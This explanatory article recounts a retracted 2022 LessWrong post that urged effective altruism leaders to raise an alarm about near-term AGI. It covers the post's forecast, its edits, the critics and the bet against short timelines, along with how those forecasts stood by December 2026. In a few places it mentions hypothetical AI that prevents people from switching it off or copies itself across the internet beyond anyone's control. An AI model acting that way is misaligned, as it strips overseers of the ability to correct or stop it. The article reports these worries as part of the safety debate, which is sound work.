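# "Not Relevant" and the 2022 call for effective altruism's leaders to raise the alarm about near-term AGI

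## What the post said, and how it changed within days

On 8 April 2022 a pseudonymous user of the online forum LessWrong, "Not Relevant", published a short post asking the leaders of effective altruism to sound an alarm about artificial intelligence. The author argued from one week's research papers that dangerously capable AI could be only a few years away. Two days later the author withdrew the request, though not the forecast, so the post is now titled *[RETRACTED] It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022).

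LessWrong is a forum about reasoning and AI where much of the early argument over the dangers of AI took place. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, and it was a main early funder of work on AI safety. It has no president or governing body, so "EA leadership" here means an informal group of funders and heads of organisations. The author named only one, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest grantmaker.

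Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. The author gave no exact test for it. "Timelines" are estimates of how long it will take until such AI exists, and "short" usually means within about ten years. A "fast takeoff" is a very rapid rise from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI, usually through AI improving itself. Forum writers also call it "FOOM", and those who take the idea most literally mean weeks or hours. Someone can expect short timelines without expecting a fast takeoff, or the reverse. The author mixed the two up at first, which explains much of the editing that followed.

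### The fire alarm

The image in the title comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's October 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about risks from AI, starts with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Five of eight groups of three did not react or report it, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which each person tries to look calm while glancing at others who are doing the same.

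Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm breaks this deadlock even though it is weak evidence of fire. Most alarms are false, and smoke from under a door is a better sign. But an alarm creates common knowledge. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out.

Yudkowsky claims that no development will ever serve as a fire alarm for AGI. There will be signs that it is coming, but people will always be able to argue about them. He supports this partly with history. Wilbur Wright guessed in 1901 that powered flight would take another fifty years, but he and his brother managed it in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90% sure in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and he oversaw one himself in 1942. Yudkowsky also recalls asking a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not manage within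 two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers, one naming a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything and the other a high score on a set of pronoun puzzles.

Two famous misses are weak evidence of how often experts miss, and Yudkowsky grants that people also said "fifty years" when fifty years was right. The essay cites better evidence, a survey of 352 AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people within 121 years. A random subset answered a nearly identical question about every task, and their figure was 44 years. Experts whose answers change that much with the wording probably do not have a forecast that others can rely on in deciding how long to wait. Yudkowsky advised starting work without waiting for a signal that everybody accepts.

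Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, replied in September 2021. Grace (2021) tentatively accepts that people hold back for fear of looking scared, but doubts that alarms fix this. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment with a fire alarm ringing, the person alone still got up to investigate, and people among actors still stayed put. Grace also cites a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store that killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had been unwilling to leave their meals. Grace says it is uncertain how far embarrassment explains those deaths. If alarms often fail, people cannot rely on them to make leaving socially acceptable. When alarms do help, it may be because they let a cautious person point to something other than their own judgement.

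So Grace doesn't think AGI is unusual in lacking an alarm, since few dangers have one. People are slower to act when others are watching, but they aren't paralysed. Concern builds as evidence accumulates and as some people raise the problem early despite the embarrassment. Grace admits that this process is not obviously adequate.

Yudkowsky's argument does not quite rule out what Not Relevant asked for. Yudkowsky wrote about events in AI research, while the post asked respected people to make an announcement. Karnofsky, or someone of similar standing, could perhaps have made it acceptable inside EA to act as if AGI were near, whatever the papers proved. But Grace's picture fits what happened better, since one person raised the problem early, under a pseudonym, and apologised within two days.

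An announcement of that kind would have been a real change of position. A commenter under the post quoted Karnofsky's published estimate, which gave "transformative AI" a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by the end of the century. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, which is not quite the same as AGI. The commenter thought these dates reasonable, if a little early, and strongly disagreed that AGI had more than a 10% chance of arriving within ten years. Not Relevant's probability was about three times Karnofsky's 2036 figure, for a period half as long. The comparison is rough because the two forecasts were of different things, but the gap is too wide for definitions alone to explain.

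### Three versions in three days

The post went up at 16:07 UTC on 8 April, according to LessWrong (2022). Its original opening survives in comments that quoted it before it changed. The author thought it "quite likely" that the world was already in a fast takeoff, and estimated that cheaper computing and the priorities of AI organisations would bring these systems to AGI in 2 to 5 years. The original title also used the phrase "fast takeoff".

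Readers objected to the term. One asked what it meant here, since AI systems were not yet substantially speeding up the improvement of AI systems. The author answered, "I might be abusing the phrase?", and explained that the situation called for short timelines but did not literally involve self-improvement. Another reader, a self-described non-expert, asked why the papers pointed to a fast takeoff and not a slow one. The author conceded that the title was a mistake and that the papers were clearer evidence about timelines than about takeoff speed. Rafael Harth mentioned that authors can edit their titles, and the author changed it.

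People usually quote the second version, in which Not Relevant called it "very possible (>30%)" that the world was in the last stretch before AGI, with 3 to 7 years until AI systems became extremely dangerous. This version was in place by 21:41 UTC on 9 April, when Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu quoted it in their offer to bet against short timelines, *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*.

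| | First version (8 April) | Second version (by 9 April) | Edit of 10 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | Already under way | "Less clear" | Not at all clear that it would follow |
| Probability | "Quite likely" | More than 30% | Author stands by it |
| Time left | 2 to 5 years | 3 to 7 years | No new figure |
| End point | AGI | "Extremely dangerous" capability | "Roughly-human AGI" |
| Call for an alarm | Yes | Yes | Withdrawn |

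The new figures were more cautious. The window moved from April 2024–April 2027 to April 2025–April 2029, and "quite likely" became 30%. It is harder to say whether the change of predicted outcome was also more cautious, because a system could be extremely dangerous well short of AGI, or could match people at most work and do little harm, and the author set no test for either. The 30% also appears in the reply about the mistaken title, as the chance that someone could combine the abilities in the papers into one working system after perhaps five years of parallel research. It is less clear why the dates changed.

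Other edits also softened the post. The author first wrote that building an AI agent capable of long-term decisions "should not take long". A commenter called that a pretty strong claim, and the post now says it is "altogether possible" that it would not take long. Another commenter advised against campaigning among the general public, arguing that public opinion changes slowly. The author replied that "public advocacy" should have read "within-expert advocacy", meaning persuasion among AI researchers, and promised to fix it. An early copy links to four pieces of work, including OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, while the post now links to three. The author did not revise everything, and near the end still asks readers whether they put the chance of being "currently within a fast takeoff" below 30%.

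In an edit on 10 April, the author retracted the call for a fire alarm. The author left the same notice under at least eight comments, explaining that "this and other comments" had led to the retraction. One of those commenters, who was close to EA's leaders, complained that the post contained no plan. Another feared that a successful alarm would produce hasty and badly aimed government policy. A third objected that the author had named no event by which anyone could later judge the forecast. In reply, the author still disagreed with this commenter about the probabilities, but accepted the complaint about testable events and admitted having been vague about what could go wrong.

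Not Relevant now calls the post "rash and ill-conceived" in a notice at the top, apologises for it, and explains it as an expression of exasperation at the week's news. The author adds that readers should probably trust the author's opinions less in future. Not Relevant gives two reasons for dropping the alarm. First, it was unlikely to lead to the calculated, concerted effort that coordination would need. Second, it was not at all clear that AGI built in the way the author expected would quickly "FOOM", which was the main worry behind such an alarm.

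The author explicitly stood by the "claims on roughly-human AGI probability" and the view that the news had shortened timelines across machine learning. The rest of the text stayed up "as a record", including the warning that nobody knows how to build a goal-directed AI that will not prevent people from turning it off, the plea not to build such systems, and an offer of $1,000 to anyone who found a new flaw in the reasoning. The author did not specifically retract any of this, although the apology covers the whole post.

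The second version gives a probability only for extremely dangerous systems, not for "roughly-human AGI", so it is a little unclear how much of the original forecast survives. The natural reading is that the author still put more than 30% on AI of about human ability within 3 to 7 years, but no longer claimed to know how quickly anything stronger would follow. That matches a comment in the thread where the author called the papers better evidence of AGI than of FOOM, and wondered whether AGI looking so straightforward was evidence against a quick step to superintelligence.

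The same comment makes the second reason for the retraction look weak. The author added that large clusters of AIs as able as the mathematician John von Neumann could do civilisation-ending damage without rapid self-improvement. If so, doubts about a fast takeoff remove only part of the case for an alarm. The first reason does not depend on takeoff speed, and it seems to be the one most of the critics had pressed.

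### Reception

The economics blog Marginal Revolution discussed the post the same month. *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* (2022) reported that the author had "retracted the argument", and joked that LessWrong is one of the few places where people can be shamed for not being Bayesian enough. That overstates the retraction, because the author's apology includes a paragraph standing by the forecast. The blog's copy of the apology lacks that paragraph, which the author may have added later. The blog focused on the more general question of which signals should lead people to shut a system down, and whether those signals would come too late. It compared the problem to a pandemic, which is easiest to stop when car accidents still kill more people each day and a lockdown looks absurd.

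On LessWrong itself the post drew a great deal of argument and a middling score. LessWrong later showed it with 109 points and 163 comments. Among the fifty highest-scoring posts of April 2022 that put it around thirty-fifth by points and third by comments. (The totals drift as people go on voting, and another listing on LessWrong (2022) has 115 points and 166 comments.)

At one point the post had 117 points, or "karma", from 124 votes. A commenter called "lc", who had written the month's top-scoring post, took this to mean that it was highly controversial for the forum. Votes on LessWrong carry different weights, because votes from established users count for more and anyone can cast a strong vote. By lc's estimate, a typical post earns about two points per vote, and this one had earned less than one. The inference looks sound. If every vote had counted for two points, about 91 would have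 been in favour and 33, or about a quarter, against. The true split depends on who voted and how strongly, which can't be determined from the totals. Barnett and Besiroglu's offer to bet against short timelines ended up with 199 points.

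## The forecast: from three papers to dangerous AI in three to seven years

Not Relevant first supported the forecast with four links, as the copy on Marginal Revolution shows, but later removed the one to OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The remaining three are to work by Google researchers, all from the week before the post. One leads to the company's announcement of a language model called PaLM. The other two lead to tweets, one by Andy Zeng, the first author of the paper *Socratic Models*, and one by Karol Hausman, an author of a paper on a kitchen robot system called SayCan. An August follow-up on LessWrong, *Google AI integrates PaLM with robotics* (2022), confirms that Hausman's April tweet was about SayCan. The only evidence that Zeng's tweet was about *Socratic Models* is his name and the date, but they leave little doubt.

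### What the three papers did

PaLM was a very large language model, a program that predicts the next piece of a text. It had 540 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, reported that it beat earlier large models on 28 of 29 English-language tasks when given only a few examples of each. It also solved 58% of a set of school mathematics problems after being given eight worked examples with the intermediate steps. The best earlier system, which was trained on 7,500 problems and used a calculator, had reached 55%. Children aged 9 to 12 average 60%. On 58 other tasks, scores rose steadily with model size and showed no sign of levelling off. That probably mattered most for a forecast, because it suggested that still larger models would do better.

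*Socratic Models* (Zeng, Attarian et al., 2022) combined existing models without further training by passing text between them. To caption a photograph, an image model picks likely places and objects from long lists, and a template puts those words into a prompt. A language model then writes several captions, and the image model picks the one that fits best. On 100 test images, this method scored 44.5 on a standard measure, compared with 18.0 for the best earlier system that had no training on captions and 152.4 for a system that had such training. The same approach turned video from a wearable camera into a written log, so that a language model could answer questions such as why the wearer had gone to the front porch. It could also plan simple pick-and-place tasks for a robot. However, people wrote the templates by hand and decided how the models would work together.

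Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, used a language model to choose actions for a mobile robot with one arm. The robot had a fixed list of skills, such as finding a sponge or picking up a can. At each step the system gave every skill a score and carried out the one with the highest:

score = P(the skill is a useful next step, given the instruction) × P(the skill will succeed, given what the robot can see)

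The language model supplies the first probability, and a "value function" supplies the second. The team trained the value function by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Asked for help with a spilled drink, a language model alone may suggest a vacuum cleaner, even if none is available. SayCan's answer was to find a sponge, pick it up and bring it over.

The version that Not Relevant would have seen used an older language model, FLAN. Given 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, it chose a correct plan 70% of the time and completed the task 61% of the time. With PaLM, in a revision that August, those figures rose to 84% and 74%. Ahn and colleagues describe this as halving the errors. Planning failures did fall by about half, from 30% to 16%, but failures to complete the task fell by only a third, from 39% to 26%. In a real kitchen, the PaLM version completed 60% of the tasks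 and 47% of the longest ones. When the team added tasks involving drawers, it planned all of them correctly but completed only a third. It also had little means of detecting when a skill had failed.

The three results were less independent than they may have looked. They came from one company, and three people (Zeng, Brian Ichter and Vincent Vanhoucke) co-wrote both papers behind the tweets. One reader wondered whether the announcements had clustered before a conference, but another could not find a deadline that fitted well. The results are still real, but "three in a week" is weaker evidence that the whole field had sped up.

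### From working parts to dangerous AI

The author never wrote out the full argument, but most of it appears in the comments under *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm*. PaLM could reason in steps, *Socratic Models* showed that text could connect sight to reasoning, and SayCan turned text into action. The author thought these were a large part of what someone would need to build a real-world version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program.

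In another, more specific comment, the author asked readers to imagine EfficientZero, a reinforcement learning system that learns video games from relatively little play, with language as its internal picture of the world. The author asked which of the necessary pieces had not "been shown to basically work in the last week". The comment claimed that the combined system would be roughly as capable as a dog, leaving aside movement, and that nobody could predict what it would become after a thousandfold increase in scale, which might come from cheaper computing or higher spending. The author left out how to fix EfficientZero's known limits, to avoid giving irresponsible readers a research plan. That may have been prudent, but it also meant that nobody could check whether the proposed fixes would work.

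The probabilities are loose too. The author gave more than 30% both for combining the parts within about five years and for extremely dangerous AI within three to seven. Unless AI becomes dangerous by some other route, the second outcome requires the first plus a great deal of scaling, so it should be less likely over a similar period. The two estimates don't strictly contradict each other, since "more than 30%" can cover two different numbers, but they look more like one strong impression than a calculation.

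### The replies in 2022

The commenter who had called the claim about long-term planning "pretty strong" added that the rest of the post did not justify it. The author replied "You're completely right" and explained that the post was meant to coordinate people who already found the remaining steps easy. This is a poor defence of a forecast, since it gives everyone else no reason to change their minds.

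A more technical critic argued that making these models bigger could not produce AGI. Language models failed at arithmetic on numbers longer than those they had trained on, and moving from GPT-2 to the much larger GPT-3 had not helped much. DeepMind had to program a search procedure into its game-playing system AlphaZero because the network could not learn one. But the critic had no idea how hard these limits would be to remove, and conceded that a single paper might do it.

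Aidan O'Gara, the commenter who had quoted Karnofsky's estimate and rejected short timelines, accepted that PaLM was evidence of faster progress in language but doubted whether this would carry over to the many areas where data is scarce.

O'Gara also relied on surveys of AI researchers. Another reader objected that the main one predated GPT-1 and that a new survey would surely give earlier dates. When new results came out in August, O'Gara reported that this was mostly wrong, because 4,271 researchers had answered in 2021 and their median date had moved only from 2061 to 2059. O'Gara gave the right dates but misdescribed the survey. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the organisation contacted about 4,271 people who had published in 2021, and 738 replied, between June and August 2022. They gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and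 more cheaply than people by 2059. That was 37 years away, compared with 45 years in the 2016 survey, so the wait had shortened by eight years in six years. The 2059 date also excludes answers to the question about automating every occupation, which had produced much later dates in 2016.

Sam Bowman, a professor working on language models, suspected that people who followed the field closely had already "at least partially priced in" the week's news. Bowman was looking at Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, where the forecast gave AGI more than a 10% chance of arriving before spring 2025. Bowman called this extraordinarily aggressive by conventional standards and probably a little more aggressive than Bowman's own view.

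One commenter said that Metaculus had hardly moved. Another pointed out that its median had gone from 2043 to 2039 within the week, and the first then noticed that it gave a 25% chance of AGI before April 2029. The post's forecast was therefore not far from the one on Metaculus. That may not be strong support, because the site used a median that favoured recent answers and gave no weight to past accuracy, and forecasters had no money at stake. Forecasts for a stricter version of the question were also about a decade later.

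| Forecast from 2022 | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Not Relevant | Extremely dangerous AI | More than 30%, April 2025–April 2029 |
| A commenter | The same claim | About 10%, "maybe a bit less" |
| Metaculus | AGI | 25% before April 2029 |
| O'Gara | AGI | No more than 10% by 2032 |
| Karnofsky | Transformative AI | More than 10% by 2036 |
| AI Impacts | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2059 |

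### Where the forecast stands in December 2026

The forecast's window opened in April 2025 and closes in April 2029. More than two years remain, so the forecast cannot have failed yet. Whether it has already come true depends on which outcome is meant.

In the retraction, the author stood by the forecast of roughly human-level AI. The most useful recent survey on this is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from April and May. It defines AGI as an AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance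 by 2039. The median for "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, was 2047. This test is much stricter than "roughly human", but the dates are still far later than the post's.

There is good reason to discount them. The same survey asked about the evaluator METR's measure of how long a software task, in human expert time, an AI can complete 80% of the time. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR had measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had been among the furthest behind, while AI experts were better but still too slow. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic,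 and not by much. The institute also notes in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that it had found that both its expert groups underestimated progress on three benchmarks.

Forecasters with better recent records tend to expect human-level AI sooner. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group whose median predictions about benchmarks for AI research were mostly accurate. Half of them expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030. They were largely junior AI professionals, and their accuracy about next year's scores may not extend to 2030. Still, the author's dates are harder to dismiss as eccentric now than they were in 2022.

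The forecast actually referred to "extremely dangerous" systems, and here the definition matters even more. An AI that can do hours of skilled software work can also help someone attack software, even if it fails at other tasks. If that is dangerous enough, there is a good case that the forecast has already come true. The post described something worse, a system that copies itself across the internet and that nobody can turn off. No AI has escaped human control in that way, though a system might be capable of it before one did it. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This result shows how widely the worry has spread, but it can't establish which of the two descriptions today's systems meet.

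The author's edits removed fast takeoff from the forecast, but the evidence on it has also changed. Forecasters now try to measure how much AI speeds up its own development. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, ask when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In April, Kokotajlo moved the median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, inside the post's window. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had shortened their estimates slightly again. They now preferred a method based on how much AI speeds up engineers at these companies, partly because nobody knows what task length on METR's measure would amount to full automation.

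Automating programmers would be a step towards a fast takeoff, but progress could still slow for other reasons. Researchers who answered AI Impacts' 2022 survey gave a median 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of matching them, and 60% within thirty years. Most of them did not expect the jump the author first predicted.

EA's longer forecasts have not failed either, because most of their dates are still ahead. The best known was Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which used the human brain to estimate how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI, and then estimated when someone could afford it. O'Gara expected transformative AI later than the report did. A machine learning practitioner in the same thread expected it sooner, and put most of the probability between 6 and 12 years away. The practitioner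 argued that people can lose significant parts of their brains and remain generally intelligent, so a minimal AGI may not need the equivalent of a whole brain. Progress since then favours the practitioner's forecast over O'Gara's, though this argument may not be the reason.

### What drove the progress

The author expected most of the progress to come from "Moore's law and organizational prioritization". Researchers largely agreed about the importance of cheaper computing. AI Impacts asked them to imagine that the cost of hardware had fallen by a factor of 5 over a period in which it really fell by a factor of 20. The median answer was that AI would have made 60% less progress. The corresponding answers were 50% less for half as much progress in algorithms and 35% less for half the funding. These are opinions about the years before 2022, but they support the author's emphasis. Organizations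 also changed their priorities. By January 2026, AI companies had yearly revenues of tens of billions of dollars and were building single data centres that cost comparable amounts (Epoch AI, 2026).

The author was much less sure about reinforcement learning, and asked in one comment whether it might be as hard as brute-force search, since it "still doesn't really work". That doubt was mistaken. Epoch AI links the faster progress of 2025 to reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before they answer. Todd lists reinforcement learning as one of four drivers of progress, all of which have kept working. The others are initial training on large amounts of data, extra computing power when the model answers, and "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and act in steps.

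The doubt also conflicted with the author's own argument. EfficientZero is a reinforcement learning system, and SayCan relied on reinforcement learning too. Without its value functions, the PaLM version of SayCan planned correctly 67% of the time, down from 84%. Elsewhere in the thread, the author warned that "we'd still lose" if anyone retrained a whole language model on a reinforcement learning objective. So the author saw that combination as the dangerous one, but did not predict that it would become the main way to improve models.

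In 2022, one commenter objected that such systems only borrowed intelligence from people and could not learn skills that nobody had demonstrated. Reinforcement learning also weakens this objection, because it lets a model improve from the results of its own attempts when there is a way to check them.

The idea that developers could build agents by joining working parts has held up well, since scaffolding does much the same job as the templates in *Socratic Models*. But the agents that mattered most write software rather than work in kitchens. Because software has plenty of examples and quick automatic tests, success there does not resolve O'Gara's doubt about areas where data is scarce, even though O'Gara's 10% now looks too low.

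### What one outcome can say about a 30% forecast

Suppose the author's figure was exactly 30%, the commenter who preferred 10% meant exactly that, and everyone agrees in April 2029 on whether dangerous AI has arrived. If it has, the evidence favours the author by 3 to 1, because the author gave that outcome a probability of 0.30 and the commenter gave it 0.10. If it hasn't, the evidence favours the commenter by 9 to 7, because the commenter gave that outcome 0.90 and the author gave it 0.70.

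Someone who began by trusting both figures equally would be 75% in favour of the author's after a success, but only 56% in favour of the commenter's after a failure. An event with a 30% chance fails to happen seven times in ten, so one failure is only weak evidence against a 30% forecast. It would take five failures in a row, on unrelated forecasts with the same two probabilities, to outweigh one success. Even after a success, it would take a long record of forecasts to show whether 30% was better than 20% or 60%.

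The author in fact wrote "more than 30%". The higher the figure was, the more a failure would count against it. At 50%, a failure would favour the commenter by 9 to 5.

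## The bet against the forecast

Barnett and Besiroglu thought the forecast was "strongly overstated" and worried that EA's leaders would respond hastily. On 9 April 2022, a day after the post, they offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. AGI had no agreed test, so they listed seven events they thought would be very easy for an AI only a few steps short of it, and bet that no more than one would happen. Takers could choose even odds with a deadline of 1 January 2026, or 3:1 odds in Barnett and Besiroglu's favour with a deadline of 1 January 2030.

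| Event | Threshold |
|---|---|
| MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects | More than 80% in every subject |
| One very large training run | More than 10^30 arithmetic operations, or computing worth $1 billion at cloud prices, for a single model (self-driving excluded) |
| MATH, a set of school competition problems | More than 90%, with no calculator and no running of code |
| APPS, a set of programming problems | More than 80% of the competition-level problems, with one attempt each and every test case passed |
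| International Mathematical Olympiad | A gold medal, on questions clearly absent from the training data |
| Dishwashing robot | Loads an ordinary dishwasher, unloads it and stacks the dishes in under 120% of the average human time, with errors in fewer than 1% of tests |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles |

The detailed terms were stricter than these one-line versions. A benchmark score did not count if the developer had broken the benchmark's rules or trained on the test questions. A video of a dishwashing robot counted only if it came with a malfunction rate and allowed someone to time at least ten dishes. Tesla itself had to publish the error rate for all normal weather and roads, including mistakes that a human driver had stepped in to prevent. One reader asked why only Tesla counted, when the big advance might come from Waymo or another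 company.

### Who should have accepted

At even odds, a taker needed to be more than 50% confident that at least two events would happen by 2026. At 3:1 the taker risked three dollars to win one, and so needed more than 75% confidence for 2030. If the seven events were independent and each had the same probability p, then:

P(at least two) = 1 − (1 − p)^7 − 7p(1 − p)^6

This reaches 50% when p is about 23% and 75% when p is about 34%. Neither value of p seems high for someone who expects AGI soon.

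But the events were not independent, because fast progress in AI would make most of them more likely. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and each event has a 40% chance in the fast case and 6% in the slow one. Each event's average chance is still 23%, but the chance of at least two happening falls from 50% to 45%. In the extreme case, where all seven happen or none does, a taker would need 50% confidence in each event for the 2026 bet and 75% for the 2030 bet.

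The most common objection was that the offer didn't contradict the post. Not Relevant had put the probability of dangerous AI at just over 30%, but the bet was only worth taking for someone much more confident in a related claim. One reader said they roughly agreed with the post but still wouldn't take the bet.

The arithmetic mostly supports this reader. Suppose someone gives the post's scenario a 30% chance and is certain that it would bring at least two of the events before either deadline. To accept the 2030 bet, they would also have to think there was at least a 64% chance of two events happening if the scenario were false. For the 2026 bet, the figure is only 29%. It would be higher for anyone less than certain, and certainty about 2026 was hard to justify because the post's own window ran to April 2029. A believer could therefore reasonably turn down both bets, although turning down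 the 2026 bet needed more explanation.

Barnett replied that the events fell so far short of AGI that Not Relevant should have given them a probability far above 30%. He said he would be "genuinely baffled" by anyone who thought AGI was imminent while AI still couldn't drive well, wash dishes or solve mathematics word problems. Not Relevant answered that an AI could be extremely good at software engineering, and dangerous for that reason, even if it understood the physical world little better than the systems of 2022 did. Driving and handling objects, by contrast, required much better vision and control. Of the seven events, Not Relevant thought only the MMLU and APPS ones were likely in the world the post described, and named the two mathematics tests as the other plausible ones.

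Other critics thought the offer conceded too much. An even chance that AI would pass two such tests within four years already looked to them like a short timeline. Barnett said he was more than 50% likely to lose the 2030 bet. That was consistent with offering it, since at 3:1 he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even. He saw "a huge gap" between doing well on benchmarks and having a large effect on the economy. AI had been doing well on benchmarks since 2012, and each time people had written harder ones.

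Epoch AI makes a similar point about its own forecasters, that someone can expect AGI late without expecting slow progress on benchmarks. In practice the two views tend to go together, and the forecasters who expected human-level AI before 2030 also predicted higher benchmark scores. Barnett's position was still coherent, but it weakened the bet as a reply to the post. If AI can meet the benchmarks long before AGI, a bet on them is mostly not a bet on when AGI will arrive.

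Someone who wins a bet on a catastrophe also may not be around to spend the money. One commenter added that someone who took the 2030 bet and won would earn 33% over nearly eight years, less than the commenter expected from an index fund. The economist Bryan Caplan had addressed the first problem in a bet with Yudkowsky by paying in advance, with Yudkowsky to repay more if the world survived. Barnett and Besiroglu offered a series of two-year contracts instead, and some readers suggested high-interest loans. The problem was smaller here than in a direct bet on doom, since two of these events could easily happen while money was still useful, but it gave people with short timelines another honest reason to decline.

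### The takers, and Barnett's change of mind

Two people took the bet. Tomás B. put up $500 against the offerers' $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger put up $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 version. Helm-Burger wasn't worried about when the money would arrive, because he wanted to show that he took his beliefs seriously. He said he was betting on "frightening progress" towards a fast takeoff rather than on the takeoff itself. Not Relevant also wrote, "I think I'll take you up on the 2026 version", but is not recorded as having taken the bet.

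Barnett was later surprised that so few people had wanted to bet, and another reader wondered whether the forum's members believed their own timelines. But the two bets had used up the $1,000 on offer, and at least one reader who wanted to take part assumed it was too late. The offer's popularity is also hard to judge, because moderators put it on LessWrong's front page but left the original post on its author's personal blog. Some of the difference in votes probably came from the offer's greater visibility.

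Within three months, the offer looked worse for the people who had made it. In June 2022 Google announced Minerva, a language model specialised for mathematics, which scored more than 50% on MATH, up from the previous record of 6.9%. Barnett lowered his estimated chance of winning to about 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet, which were the break-even points for the two bets.

Barnett had only just downloaded the problems and read them. Many required little more than putting numbers into a formula, and the 6.9% score had come from a version of GPT-2, a small model that was already old. He concluded that MATH was surprisingly easy, rather than that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics. A reader objected that if existing models had been able to do the problems all along, Barnett had underestimated them and should expect AGI much sooner. The reader proposed a second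 bet on something harder than MATH. Barnett declined, saying that his mistake had been carelessness and that he didn't want to research a replacement.

By December he had moved further, and in *Updating my AI timelines* he put his median date for transformative AI at about 2047 and the most likely date at about 2035. Using ChatGPT and similar models had convinced him that long chains of reasoning were a weaker barrier than he had thought. A forecasting model he had built gave a median of 2037. He had also underestimated how quickly companies might raise their training budgets, and he now expected regulation to delay transformative AI by 3 to 10 years, down from the 20 he had once imagined. The 2047 date allowed for such delays, unrelated catastrophes and a 15% chance that he was fundamentally wrong. Without those allowances, he would have bet weakly on a date before 2039.

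These dates, much later than Not Relevant's, are for a different event. Barnett meant the first year in which the world economy grows by more than 30% above its previous peak, or something equally significant. He added that AI could be general and dangerous well before then. In a later comment, he said his median date for AGI had moved over two years from about 2030 to 2025 if AGI meant scoring very highly on college exams, and from about 2070 to 2047 if it meant radically transforming human life. The bet therefore could not settle much of the disagreement with the post, which was about which of these outcomes deserved an alarm.

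Barnett's retrospective on the bet was unusually harsh about his own reasoning. He went through the list and found a poor prediction almost everywhere:

- On MMLU, guessing gets 25%, and the trend pointed to scores above 90% within a few years. (A reader objected that 80% was still hard, since ordinary people score about 35% and experts about 90%.)
- The computing used in training had been doubling every six months, and another three and a half years of that would be enough to lose.
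- About 80% of the MATH problems were routine.
- The APPS test cases were weak enough that wrong programs could pass them.
- The criteria for the Olympiad came from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had competed in it, and Barnett now suspected that Christiano had exaggerated how hard a gold medal was.
- Most people drive well over 100,000 miles in their lives, so the Tesla threshold was lower than it sounded.

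Only the dishwashing robot still seemed right to him.

Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, although none of the seven events had clearly happened. GPT-4's reported average on MMLU was 86.4%, and some readers said this met the MMLU condition, but Barnett pointed out that an average doesn't show that every subject is above 80%. Another reader thought that a British plan to spend £900 million on a supercomputer would satisfy the training condition. Barnett answered that the $1 billion had to be the cost of one training run, not of the machine. He conceded anyway because he thought he would very probably lose, could win only on a technicality, and would otherwise face years of people announcing victory early. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023. Both paid, and one of the takers promised to spend the money on equipment for AI safety research.

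A small Manifold prediction market on the original terms, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, stayed open and gave the offerers an 8% chance in February 2025. Barnett commented on the market that his timelines had been "simply too long", and that he expected to lose unless something odd happened, such as researchers no longer publishing results on these benchmarks. Something similar did happen with some of the benchmarks.

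### The seven events by December 2026

| Event | Met by 1 January 2026? | Evidence up to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Not shown | OpenAI's o1 averaged 90.8%, but the terms require every subject |
| Training run | Not shown | Grok 4 cost about $490 million; a larger run since then is plausible |
| MATH | Almost certainly | o1 scored 94.8% in September 2024 |
| APPS | Not shown | Developers came to prefer other coding tests |
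| Olympiad gold | Yes | Gemini Deep Think, July 2025 |
| Dishwashing robot | No known demonstration | None known with the required error rate and speed |
| Tesla | No known report | None known that counts the mistakes drivers prevented |

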